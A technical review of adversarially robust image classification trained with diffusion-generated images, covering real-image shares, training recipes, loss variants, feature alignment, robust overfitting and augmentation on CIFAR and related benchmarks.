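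A mixed batch can be treated as the output of a single generator that returns a training image with its true label with probability α, and otherwise a generated image with a pseudo-label. Raising α brings this combined distribution closer to the true data distribution and makes the labels more accurate. For example, if an ordinary classifier mislabels 20% of generated CIFAR-100 images, a batch with 30% real images has about 14% wrong labels. But the classifier being trained has already seen the additional real images many times.

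A much simpler estimation problem has the same structure. Suppose someone wants to know the average of some quantity. The average of a few real measurements is correct in expectation but has variance s². A simulator provides unlimited measurements, but their average is always off by an amount b. Giving weight α to the real average and 1 − α to the simulated one results in an expected squared error of

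α²s² + (1 − α)²b²

which is smallest at α = b² / (b² + s²). If the simulator's error b is twice s, the best weight on the real measurements is 80%. If b equals s, it is 50%, and if b is half of s, it is 20%.

In the last case, the error is 0.20s² at the best weight and 0.21s² at α = 0.3, so a slightly wrong weight adds little error. Using only the simulator gives 0.25s², while using only the real measurements gives s², five times the minimum. The DDPM and EDM results look similar. Nearby shares perform about equally well, and dropping the generated images hurts performance more than dropping the real ones.

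The comparison is limited because a robust classifier does much more than average its data. A diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 photographs also reproduces some of their chance features, so its errors are not independent of theirs. The 80% and 20% in the example match the shares in the table by coincidence, through the choice of b. The example is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect. As the generator's errors shrink, the best real share should fall, and real images should add less.

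The clearest evidence that real images matter less when the generator is better comes from Gowal and colleagues, who tested two generators with the same network and the same number of images. Training on the best mix of real and generated images, rather than generated images alone, raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points with BigGAN and by only 2.3 points with the better DDPM images. In CIFAR-10 work, the real share fell from 30% to 12.5% between 2023 and 2024, but this is weaker evidence because the number of generated images and the length of training also grew.

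More real data should have the opposite effect, since it reduces s². This may be part of why Gowal and colleagues kept 80% real images on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Its images are also larger and more varied, and therefore harder to generate well, which would favor a higher share of real images.

Even with a much better generator, the best share of real images may not be zero. If a generator never produces some kind of image, more images from it won't fill the gap, but the training set may contain at least a few examples. Including the real images also requires no extra resources. These groups kept α constant throughout training and weighted all images from the same source equally, but the objective would also allow α to change over time or generated images to be weighted by quality.

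## Loss, batch size and other training settings that change with generated images

Many of the usual choices of loss, batch size and optimiser settings date from adversarial training without generated images, and only a few have been retested since. The best batch size and TRADES weight β seem to change when generated images are plentiful, although the evidence on batch size is weaker than it first appears.

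### The recipe of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues started from the code and basic setup of Rebuffi and co-authors. Their recipe for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model is:

- Network: WRN-28-10 or WRN-70-16 with SiLU activations. SiLU computes z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve in place of the sharp corner that the more common ReLU has at zero.
- Batches: 2,048 images for the best WRN-28-10 runs and 1,024 for the best WRN-70-16 run, with random crops and horizontal flips as the only augmentation. The real share is 30% with one million generated images and 20% with more.
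- Attack: PGD-10 with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255.
- Loss: TRADES with β = 5 and label smoothing of 0.1.
- Optimiser: stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Momentum carries part of the previous updates into the next one, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly each time.
- Learning rate: a cyclic schedule that peaks at 0.2 and falls along a cosine curve.
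- Weight averaging: a decay rate of 0.995.
- Final classifier: the version with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on 1,024 held-out training images, measured once per epoch.

The settings for CIFAR-100 are the same. For SVHN, β is 6 and the attack step size is 1.25/255. For TinyImageNet, β is 8. Under the ℓ2 threat model on CIFAR-10, the attack step size is 32/255. Wang and colleagues published sweeps of batch size, label smoothing and β for CIFAR-10 only. They did not test the activation function, momentum, weight decay, learning rate or averaging decay, so those values work but may not be the best for generated images.

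*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* follows Wu and colleagues in training the vision transformer ViT-B/2 with a different optimiser, Lion, with batches of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a much larger weight decay of 0.5.

### Weight averaging

In weight averaging, the training program keeps a second copy of the classifier's weights. After each update of the weights θ, it moves the copy slightly towards them:

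θ_avg ← 0.995 · θ_avg + 0.005 · θ

Training continues with θ, and θ_avg becomes the final classifier. Each update depends partly on which images happen to be in the batch, so θ keeps moving even near a good solution. Averaging cancels much of this movement.

With a decay of 0.995, about half of the weight average comes from the most recent 138 updates. Assuming one averaging step per update, that is between five and six epochs with batches of 2,048 and a third of an epoch with batches of 128. Changing the batch size without changing the decay therefore also changes how much training the average covers.

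Wang and colleagues don't report a run without weight averaging, so its contribution to their results is unknown. Rebuffi and co-authors had found that weight averaging makes augmentations such as CutMix more useful.

### Batch size

Without extra images, small batches had worked best. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), Pang and co-authors tried batches of 64 to 512 on CIFAR-10 and found 128 the best size. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with five million generated images and a WRN-28-10, and found that the largest batch was best:

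| Batch size | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 63.90 | 91.12 |
| 256 | 64.72 | 91.15 |
| 512 | 65.21 | 91.81 |
| 1,024 | 65.29 | 91.90 |
| 2,048 | 65.50 | 91.98 |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 accounts for 1.3 points of the total 1.6-point gain. Larger batches also mean fewer weight updates for the same number of epochs. Training for 400 epochs takes about 156,000 updates with batches of 128 and fewer than 10,000 with batches of 2,048.

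Wang and colleagues don't explain why larger batches help. They kept the learning rate fixed, so it may have been too high for small batches. A common rule of thumb, the linear scaling rule, changes the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. If 0.2 is right for a batch of 2,048 images, the rule gives 0.0125 for a batch of 128. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different batch size might be best under this rule.

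The paper also reports inconsistent results for batches of 512. In the batch-size runs, which supposedly lasted 400 epochs, that size reached 65.21%. Elsewhere in the paper, a WRN-28-10 with the same batch size, number of epochs and five million images reached 64.05% with 30% real images and 64.25% with 20%. The gap of about one point is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, and the paper doesn't explain it.

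The batch-size runs most likely lasted 800 epochs. The 65.29% for batches of 1,024 is close to the 65.40% and 65.53% that Wang and colleagues report for 800-epoch runs at that size. With batches of 2,048 and 20 million images, they report 63.69% after 400 epochs and 65.66% after 800, and the 65.50% in the table is much closer to the 800-epoch result.

If so, the comparison between batch sizes is still fair, but it doesn't apply to shorter training. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, batches of 512 gave 64.27% and batches of 2,048 gave 63.69%. The share of real images also differed, at 30% and 20%, but that seems to matter little. Large batches probably help only when training is long enough to make up for the smaller number of updates. Someone training for 400 epochs should probably start with batches of 512.

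### The weight β

With one million generated images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs, Wang and colleagues varied β, the weight on the TRADES term that penalises changes of prediction under attack:

| β | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.32 | 92.46 |
| 3 | 63.03 | 91.83 |
| 4 | 63.11 | 91.30 |
| 5 | 63.35 | 91.12 |
| 6 | 63.23 | 90.77 |
| 7 | 63.29 | 90.39 |
| 8 | 63.19 | 90.25 |

Raising β normally lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but here robust accuracy stops improving at β = 5. It is safer to treat it as flat from 5 to 8. Wang and colleagues describe it as getting worse, but the fall from 63.35% to 63.19% is about the size of the variation between runs. Clean accuracy keeps falling over that range, by almost 0.9 points, so there is little reason to go above 5 on CIFAR-10. A β of 3 is reasonable for anyone willing to give up 0.3 points of robust accuracy for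 0.7 points of clean accuracy.

The paper doesn't explain the plateau or include a matching sweep without generated images. It contrasts its results with the earlier ones of Zhang and colleagues, who used other networks and, in their ResNet-18 experiment, values of β no higher than about 5. The generated images may cause the plateau, but this experiment can't establish that.

### Label smoothing

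Label smoothing lowers the true class's probability in the training label from 1 to slightly less and divides the difference among the other classes. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. Training then no longer pushes the classifier's predicted probability for the true class all the way to 1. Researchers had used label smoothing to reduce robust overfitting in adversarial training without extra images.

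With one million generated images, label smoothing of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%. The 0.52-point robust gain is about three times the expected variation in the difference between two runs, so it is probably real. Smoothing of 0.2 gave practically the same robust accuracy, 63.27%, but at 0.4 it was back down to 62.87%. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive smoothing, which they say removes information about how the classes resemble one another from the classifier's scores.

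Label smoothing can make a classifier look more robust than it is by weakening the gradients that attacks use. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because accuracy against PGD-40 rose by only 0.29 points, less than the rise against the stronger AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues don't say why smoothing still helps when generated images have already removed most of the overfitting. A plausible reason is that some generated images have wrong labels, and smoothing slightly lowers the loss when the classifier predicts a different class from the label.

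### Splitting the Kullback–Leibler term

Later work changed the TRADES loss itself. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023), by Cui and co-authors, shows that the divergence term does two separate jobs. Let a be the classifier's scores for the clean image and p the resulting probabilities, and let b and q be the same for the attacked image. During training, KL(p ‖ q) has exactly the same gradients as

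¼ · Σ_j Σ_k w_jk · [ (a_j − a_k) − (b_j − b_k) ]² − Σ_j p_j log q_j, with w_jk = p_j p_k

where j and k run over the classes. The first part is a weighted squared error. It compares the gap between two classes' scores on the clean image with the same gap on the attacked image. If "cat" leads "dog" by 4 on the clean image and by 1 under attack, the pair contributes 3² = 9 times its weight. The second part is a cross-entropy with the clean image's probabilities as the label.

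The two expressions match only if the program treats some quantities as constants when it computes gradients. In the squared error, the weights w and the attacked scores b are constant, so this part changes only the clean scores. In the cross-entropy, p is constant, so this part changes only the attacked scores. The proof is a short calculation. The derivative of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to b_j is q_j − p_j, as for any cross-entropy, and its derivative with respect to a_j is

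Σ_k p_j p_k · [ (a_j − a_k) − (b_j − b_k) ]

which is also the derivative of the squared error.

Writing the loss this way lets each part be changed, and Cui and co-authors made two changes to create the improved Kullback–Leibler loss (IKL). First, they let the squared error change the attacked scores as well as the clean ones. Second, they computed the weights from average predictions for the image's class instead of from the single image, because predictions on a difficult image can be badly wrong and make its weights misleading.

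Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, added a third change, which raises the weights to the power of 0.4. A classifier that gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 assigns the pair a weight of only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even split. After the change the weights are 0.16 and 0.57, so confident predictions count for much more. The following results are for CIFAR-100:

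| Divergence term | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| original KL | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| equivalent split form | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| squared error also changes attacked scores | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| and weights raised to the power of 0.4 | 64.15 | 31.70 |
| and weights averaged over the class | 65.76 | 31.91 |

The first two rows are mathematically the same loss, so their differences of 0.33 and 0.09 points come from chance or numerical details. Letting the squared error change the attacked scores added only 0.22 points of robust accuracy, which may also be chance. A small gain is unsurprising, because Cui and colleagues were mainly trying to fix a problem in knowledge distillation, where a fixed teacher network supplies the first set of scores and the squared error therefore has no effect. In adversarial training, both parts of the loss already affect training. Most of the gain came from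 the smoother weights, and class averages mainly improved clean accuracy.

These runs evidently used no generated images, since even a WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained with one million of them reached 35.65%. The benefit is smaller with generated images. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui and co-authors replaced only the divergence term in Wang and colleagues' recipe and trained WRN-28-10 on the same EDM sets. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million images, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million images, robust accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.18% and clean accuracy from 72.58% to 73.85%.

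The gains of 0.44 and 0.35 points are slightly larger than the usual variation between runs, so the new loss is probably a small improvement. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained with ordinary TRADES, scores about three points higher than these results on both datasets.

### Robustness of the generator's own features

A diffusion model has to recognise what is in an image to remove noise from it, so its internal activations might be useful for robust classification. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) tested this without adversarial training in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*. They added noise to each CIFAR-10 image, passed it through a frozen DDPM network and trained a small classifier on the activations of one of its layers. Their three best versions reached 46%, 53% and 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 81%, 71% and 73% on clean images.

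The AutoAttack results are not reliable. AutoAttack includes the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so it should never give a higher accuracy than that attack alone, which reduced the 46% classifier to 33.4%. The cause is probably the fresh random noise in every prediction, which makes the gradients inconsistent. When Huang, Chen and Lin compensated by averaging gradients over many random draws in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the classifier's accuracy fell to 17.3%.

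Huang and co-authors also tested a simple classifier on frozen EDM features with the noise held fixed. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier but was not competitive with adversarially trained ones. The features are therefore somewhat robust, which raises the question of whether they can help train a much more robust classifier.

### Matching the classifier's features to the generator's

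Huang, Chen and Lin add a second task to adversarial training, which they call diffusion representation alignment. For each training image x with label y:

1. PGD computes the attacked image x′ as usual, and the classifier produces its internal features h(x′).
2. The program adds a little noise to the clean image, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on EDM's scale, or about 13 pixel levels. It passes the noisy image and the label through the frozen EDM network.
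3. It takes the activations at the network's narrowest point and averages them over all positions in the image, which gives a feature vector d.
4. A small three-layer network g converts h(x′) into a vector of the same length as d.
5. The program computes the loss and updates the classifier and g, but not the diffusion model.

The loss is

L = L_AT − λ · cos( g(h(x′)), d )

where L_AT is the TRADES loss, cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and λ is 1.2. The generator's features come from the clean image and the classifier's from the attacked one. The classifier therefore has to learn features like the generator's and keep them stable under attack. For generated sets larger than one million images, Huang and colleagues also use features at a second, random noise level.

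After training, g and the diffusion model are no longer needed, so predictions take no extra computation. Training takes only about 4% longer on CIFAR because the ten attack steps, which account for most of the computation, don't involve the diffusion model.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use the EDM sets of Wang and colleagues and the same EDM network that generated them:

| Classifier | Generated images | Epochs | Clean, without → with alignment (%) | Robust, without → with alignment (%) |
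|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0 | 200 | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 92.21 → 93.26 | 66.41 → 67.68 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose in every row. The results with alignment are averages of three runs with standard deviations of at most 0.2 points, so the improvement is well supported. On CIFAR-100 with one million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 35.72% to 36.27% with WRN-28-10 and from 36.52% to 37.43% with ViT-B/2. Clean accuracy rose by about 1.5 points with each. The method also works on ImageNet.

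With 20 million images, alignment and IKL give WRN-28-10 almost the same robust accuracy (67.86% and 67.75%), but alignment gives one point more clean accuracy. Alignment also does better against attacks that the classifier did not train on. These classifiers trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and under the ℓ2 threat model with ε = 0.5 they reach 71.77% with alignment, 69.61% with IKL and 70.25% with neither.

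### Why the generator's features help

The benefit seems to depend on how the generator learned its features. Huang and colleagues trained a network with the same design as EDM's encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, and used its features as the alignment target. This network was about as accurate as a simple classifier on the diffusion features, but with one million generated images, aligning to its features gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, below the 63.35% without alignment. So training on noisy images is not enough to produce the benefit, and the denoising task itself probably matters.

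The exact noise level matters much less. Standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.5 all gave between 63.91% and 64.30%. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, as the source of features gave only 63.60%, barely more than training without alignment. Stable Diffusion was also trained on images from outside CIFAR-10, so a classifier trained with it would count as using external data.

Huang and colleagues also tried attaching a classifier directly to the diffusion model's encoder and training both adversarially, without generated images. The combined model's robust accuracy was 55.76%, two points lower than that of a WRN-34-10 trained with alignment, and each epoch took 35% longer.

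### How features and generated images add to each other

Huang and colleagues argue that the generator's features and its images improve a classifier in different ways. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a classifier's features vary most, then kept only the first few and measured accuracy. The table shows how many directions a classifier needs to retain 99% of its clean accuracy, and how many give the highest robust accuracy.

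| Training | Directions for clean accuracy | Directions for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| real images only | 14 | 9 |
| with alignment | 42 | 22 |
| with generated images | 11 | 11 |
| with both | 15 | 23 |

Generated images slightly reduce the number of directions needed for clean accuracy, while alignment increases it. Alignment also roughly doubles the number that gives the best robust accuracy, with or without generated images. This fits the claim that generated images concentrate the information about classes, while alignment adds robust features that the classifier would not otherwise learn. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of directions does not measure robustness. Generated images raise robust accuracy far more than alignment does, but hardly change the number of directions that gives the best robust accuracy.

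The gains from alignment and from generated images partly overlap. Alignment adds 2.44 points of robust accuracy without generated images, 0.74 with one million and 0.55 with 20 million for the WideResNets. The networks and training lengths differ, so these figures measure the decline only roughly, but IKL shows a similar pattern, adding 1.88 points over the same baseline without generated images and 0.44 with 20 million. A method that works well on the original 50,000 images may therefore keep only a fraction of its benefit once generated images are added, so it needs to be tested with them.

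## Effect on robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a fall in test robust accuracy late in adversarial training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. It used to make long training harmful. With enough generated images, the last checkpoint of a run (the weights saved at its end) is about as good as the best one, and longer training helps. Methods that mainly reduce robust overfitting may therefore help less with generated images, because the images already remove it.

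### The fall in accuracy and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked test accuracy throughout training. They cut the learning rate sharply at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy against PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% (43.2% robust error) shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving even after a network fits all its training images.

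The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table gives robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ threat model, with ε = 8/255 except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Best (%) | Final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

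Under ℓ2, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly gave a smoother curve with a lower peak, but accuracy still fell afterwards. Wider networks did better at both their best and last checkpoints, but the gap remained at every width.

The standard remedy is early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last. Choosing it by test accuracy would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose by robust accuracy on those. The PreActResNet-18 checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set.

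Much of the apparent advantage of newer losses over plain PGD training came from early stopping. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% against a 20-step attack, but accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end of training. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack.

Neither stronger augmentation nor penalties on large weights did better than early stopping. Only adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs clearly did better, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8%. It also mostly removed the late decline, but accuracy swung by several points from one epoch to the next, so early stopping was still needed to avoid ending on a bad epoch.

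### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for robust overfitting is that 50,000 images are too few. Wang and colleagues call this a widely held belief, but they say the cause is still in dispute.

Another explanation is that the classifier memorises difficult images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a classifier got them wrong during training. Test robust accuracy began to fall just as the classifier began to fit the 10,000 hardest images, while its accuracy on the 10,000 easiest hardly changed. Removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

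In a further test with the 5,000 hardest images, the classifier reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them if they were in its training set and 0% if they were not. The 0% is partly a result of the selection, since classifiers tend to get these images wrong, so memorisation does not explain the whole gap. Removing hard images gained only 1.6 points, which is small compared with the usual fall in robust accuracy, so they are probably only part of the cause of robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to the labels, which give the true class a probability of exactly 1 and so reward the classifier for memorising even doubtful cases.

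A third account concerns the shape of the loss. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, and sharp minima tend to generalise poorly. According to *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), perturbing the weights during training leads to flatter minima and reduces the fall in robust test accuracy, but doesn't prevent it. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) connects memorisation with a different kind of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss changes with the image instead of the weights. Adversarial training flattens the loss within the permitted distance of each training image but leaves it very steep just outside.

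These explanations are compatible. A network trained on too few images may memorise the hard ones and so reach a sharp minimum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. It replaces cross-entropy in the attack with a measure based on the margin between the true class and the other classes, and reports that robust overfitting disappears. If this result holds widely, a shortage of data cannot be the whole cause.

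### Best and last checkpoints with generated images

Rebuffi and co-authors prevented robust overfitting with one million DDPM images in 2021. Wang and colleagues later measured how many generated images this takes. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM-generated images, using batches of 512 images, 30% of them real. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD-40 accuracy on the held-out images. The second column is calculated from these settings, under which a run draws 14 million generated images in total.

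| Generated images | Average uses of each | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, last (%) | Change from best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 91 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.50 | +0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05 | 0 |
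| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.28 | +0.09 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.16 | −0.11 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 395 | 64.51 | −0.02 |

The fall in robust accuracy shrinks as the number of generated images grows and is gone by 500,000. Most of the change comes between 100,000 and 200,000 images, although the −0.80 figure may slightly understate the fall. In the same run, PGD-40 accuracy fell by 1.37 points from the highest value Wang and colleagues recorded at any epoch. The differences from 500,000 images upwards are no larger than ordinary variation between runs.

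The comparison between 50,000 and one million generated images is good evidence that the number of distinct images matters, because the network, the amount of training and the share of real images stay the same. The first step in the table is weaker evidence, because adding any generated images also cuts the share of real images from 100% to 30%.

The timing of the peak suggests that repetition drives the effect. Without generated images, accuracy peaked after 91 passes over the training set. With 50,000 generated images, each had appeared about 120 times at the peak, and with 100,000 about 96 times. Two further runs without generated images used batches four times as large and peaked at epochs 86 and 88, although one lasted 800 epochs instead of 400. Neither the number of weight updates nor the position in the learning-rate schedule would predict such similar timing, but this evidence comes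 from only five runs.

The table doesn't show whether robust overfitting comes from a shortage of data or from memorisation, because a larger set also means fewer repeats of each image, including the hard ones. Sharp minima also remain a possible cause, since more varied data could lead to flatter minima and Wang and colleagues did not report flatness. Two milder remedies, weight averaging and label smoothing, were not enough on their own, as the classifier trained without generated images used both and still lost nine points.

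Wang and colleagues also noticed that training accuracy falls as the generated set grows, and concluded that some of the EDM images are hard to classify robustly. That may be true, but the same generator made all the sets, so a larger set should not contain a higher proportion of hard images (apart from the effect of filtering). Training accuracy more likely falls because the classifier has less opportunity to memorise.

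With one million generated images, robust accuracy at the last checkpoint rose by 18.2 points, from 45.29% to 63.50%. About half of this gain comes from removing the decline late in training, and early stopping alone would have recovered those 9.1 points without any new images. The other half comes from a higher peak accuracy.

### Longer training

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only the length of training. They used 20 million generated images and batches of 2,048 images, 20% of them real. Each row is a separate training run of WRN-28-10.

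| Epochs | Best checkpoint, robust (%) | Last checkpoint, robust (%) | Last checkpoint without generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63.69 | 63.84 | 44.89 |
| 800 | 65.66 | 65.63 | 44.58 |
| 1,200 | 66.31 | 66.60 | not run |
| 1,600 | 67.14 | 67.10 | not run |
| 2,000 | 67.22 | 67.17 | not run |
| 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.30 | not run |

Training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 added about 3.5 points of robust accuracy and about one point of clean accuracy. The first 400 extra epochs added 1.8 points of robust accuracy, while the last 800 added only 0.2, which could be chance. Without generated images, doubling the training length did not help even with early stopping, and the best checkpoint's robust accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13%.

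Early stopping hardly matters with 20 million generated images. It never improved on the last checkpoint by more than 0.05 points, and in the 1,200-epoch run, the checkpoint from early stopping was 0.29 points worse than the last. Wang and colleagues still kept it as a default. It adds little overhead and still protects against robust overfitting when the recipe is reused with a small generated set.

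Long training probably became useful because the classifier keeps training on new images. A run of 400 epochs draws 16 million generated images from the set of 20 million, so each image appears less than once on average. The loss on an image the classifier has never seen is a fair estimate of its loss on everything the generator can produce, so reducing that loss also improves the classifier on new generated images. Memorising an image doesn't help if the image doesn't appear again. Even after 2,400 epochs, each generated image has appeared only about five times.

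With enough generated images, the classifier can also benefit from the whole final phase of training, when a low learning rate normally lets the weights settle into a better solution. Without generated images, the best checkpoint came at epoch 86 of 400, before most of the fall in the learning rate. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, accuracy jumped when the learning rate first dropped, but overfitting soon erased the gain.

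The real images, however, are still repeated many times. Each one appeared about 480 times in the 2,400-epoch run, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images, which lost almost ten points. So heavy repetition of the real images does no visible harm when they make up only a fifth of each batch.

### The remaining gap between training and test accuracy

A classifier that doesn't get worse late in training can still be much more robust on its training images than on new ones. Without generated images, this gap was nearly 60 points at the last epoch. Generated images narrow it, but Wang and colleagues found no further significant improvement from sets larger than 500,000 in their 400-epoch runs. They suspected that the WRN-28-10 was too small to use all the images.

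Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, under certain conditions, a large enough network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still generalise well, but that some gap in robust accuracy is inevitable. With generated images, part of the gap also comes from the difference between generated and real images, which sampling more images from the same generator would not remove. Gowal and colleagues measured this difference at 5.74 points for DDPM.

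### Larger classifiers and poorer images

Larger classifiers can memorise more, so they might need more images to avoid overfitting. Wang and colleagues published the gap between the best and last checkpoints only for WRN-28-10. The larger classifiers trained since then have also used far more images. Bartoldson and colleagues used networks of up to 316 million parameters for their scaling laws, but they generated enough images that each appeared only about once in training, which largely rules out overfitting through repetition.

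The longest run was Wu and colleagues' training of a ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs. Each generated image appeared about ten times at most, and overfitting evidently did not cancel the benefit of the extra training. Nobody seems to have repeated the sweep from 50,000 to 500,000 images with a network of this size, although a difference would be most likely to appear there.

A huge set of poor images would still prevent repetition, but the classifier might gradually learn the generator's mistakes, and longer training would then lower accuracy on real photographs. The EDM runs show no sign of this up to 2,400 epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues used generated sets with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, so training on the worst set for different numbers of epochs would be a reasonable test.

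### Whether extra data removes the cause

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, argue that robust overfitting and the need for data are separate problems. They start from uniform stability, which limits how much the loss on any image can change when one training image is replaced. A stable algorithm has a small gap between training and test loss. For T weight updates and n training images, the bounds for stochastic gradient descent grow in proportion to

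- T^q / n in ordinary training;
- T^q · ε + T^q / n in adversarial training,

where q is between 0 and 1. The extra term arises because taking the worst perturbation makes the loss less smooth. It doesn't shrink as n grows, so the bound allows overfitting to get worse with longer training even if the supply of images is infinite. The term does grow with ε, which fits the finding in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) that robust overfitting is severe at 8/255 and much milder at 2/255.

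Xiao and colleagues propose keeping a slow-moving average u of the weights w and adding a penalty (p/2)‖w − u‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights towards their average. In their experiments, this reduced the drop in robust accuracy late in training without any new images. They argue that the method removes the overfitting, and that additional data then raises the robust accuracy the classifier can reach.

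Test accuracy kept rising with T in the 20-million-image runs, contrary to the pessimistic reading of the bound. This is consistent with the bound itself, which only limits how bad overfitting could get. Wang and colleagues also used weight averaging, which Xiao and colleagues say plays a similar role to their method. Averaging alone was clearly not enough on 50,000 images, but it may still have helped with 20 million. Repeating the long runs without it would show whether the images alone are enough to prevent robust overfitting.

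The remedy works very well in practice, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes the recipe of Wang and colleagues as arguably the most effective answer to robust overfitting so far. But models still overfit in the runs with 50,000 and 100,000 generated images. If overfitting sets in after each generated image has appeared roughly 60 to 120 times, a WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images and a real share of 30% would start to overfit after about 2,000 to 3,500 epochs. With 20 million generated images and a real share of 20%, it would take at least 30,000 epochs. These estimates are rough extrapolations from a few short runs, and a larger network might overfit sooner.

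The classifier may also still be memorising the hardest real photographs while the generated images keep its test accuracy high. Researchers could settle this by comparing its robust accuracy on those photographs during a long run with that of a classifier that never trained on them. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for training on CIFAR-10's own images, and it would be easy to repeat with generated images in each batch.

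## Cropping, CutMix and other augmentations alongside generated images

Augmentation adds variety to a small training set with much less compute than generating new images. The training program randomly alters each image every time it draws one. On CIFAR-10's own images, a good augmentation can add about three points of robust accuracy. With a million generated images, most or all of that gain disappears, and some augmentations seem to do slight harm.

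### The augmentations

- Pad-and-crop adds a border, usually four pixels wide, and cuts out a random 32-by-32 area. Most recipes also flip half of the images horizontally.
- Cutout blanks out a random patch.
- CutMix replaces a random rectangle with part of another image and mixes the two labels to match.
- Mixup blends two whole images and their labels.
- AutoAugment applies a sequence of changes to colour and geometry, chosen by an automated search for high accuracy in ordinary training.
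- RandAugment picks from similar changes at random and has only a few settings to tune.
- IDBH, which Li and Spratling published in 2023, combines a form of cropping, changes to colour and shape, and random erasing. Its designers tuned it for adversarial training.

### Weight averaging and augmentation

Cutout, CutMix and mixup all improve ordinary classifiers, but by 2020 three groups, including Rice and colleagues, had found that such methods did not improve robust accuracy. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) improved robust accuracy with all three by combining them with weight averaging, in which the final classifier uses a running average of the model's weights.

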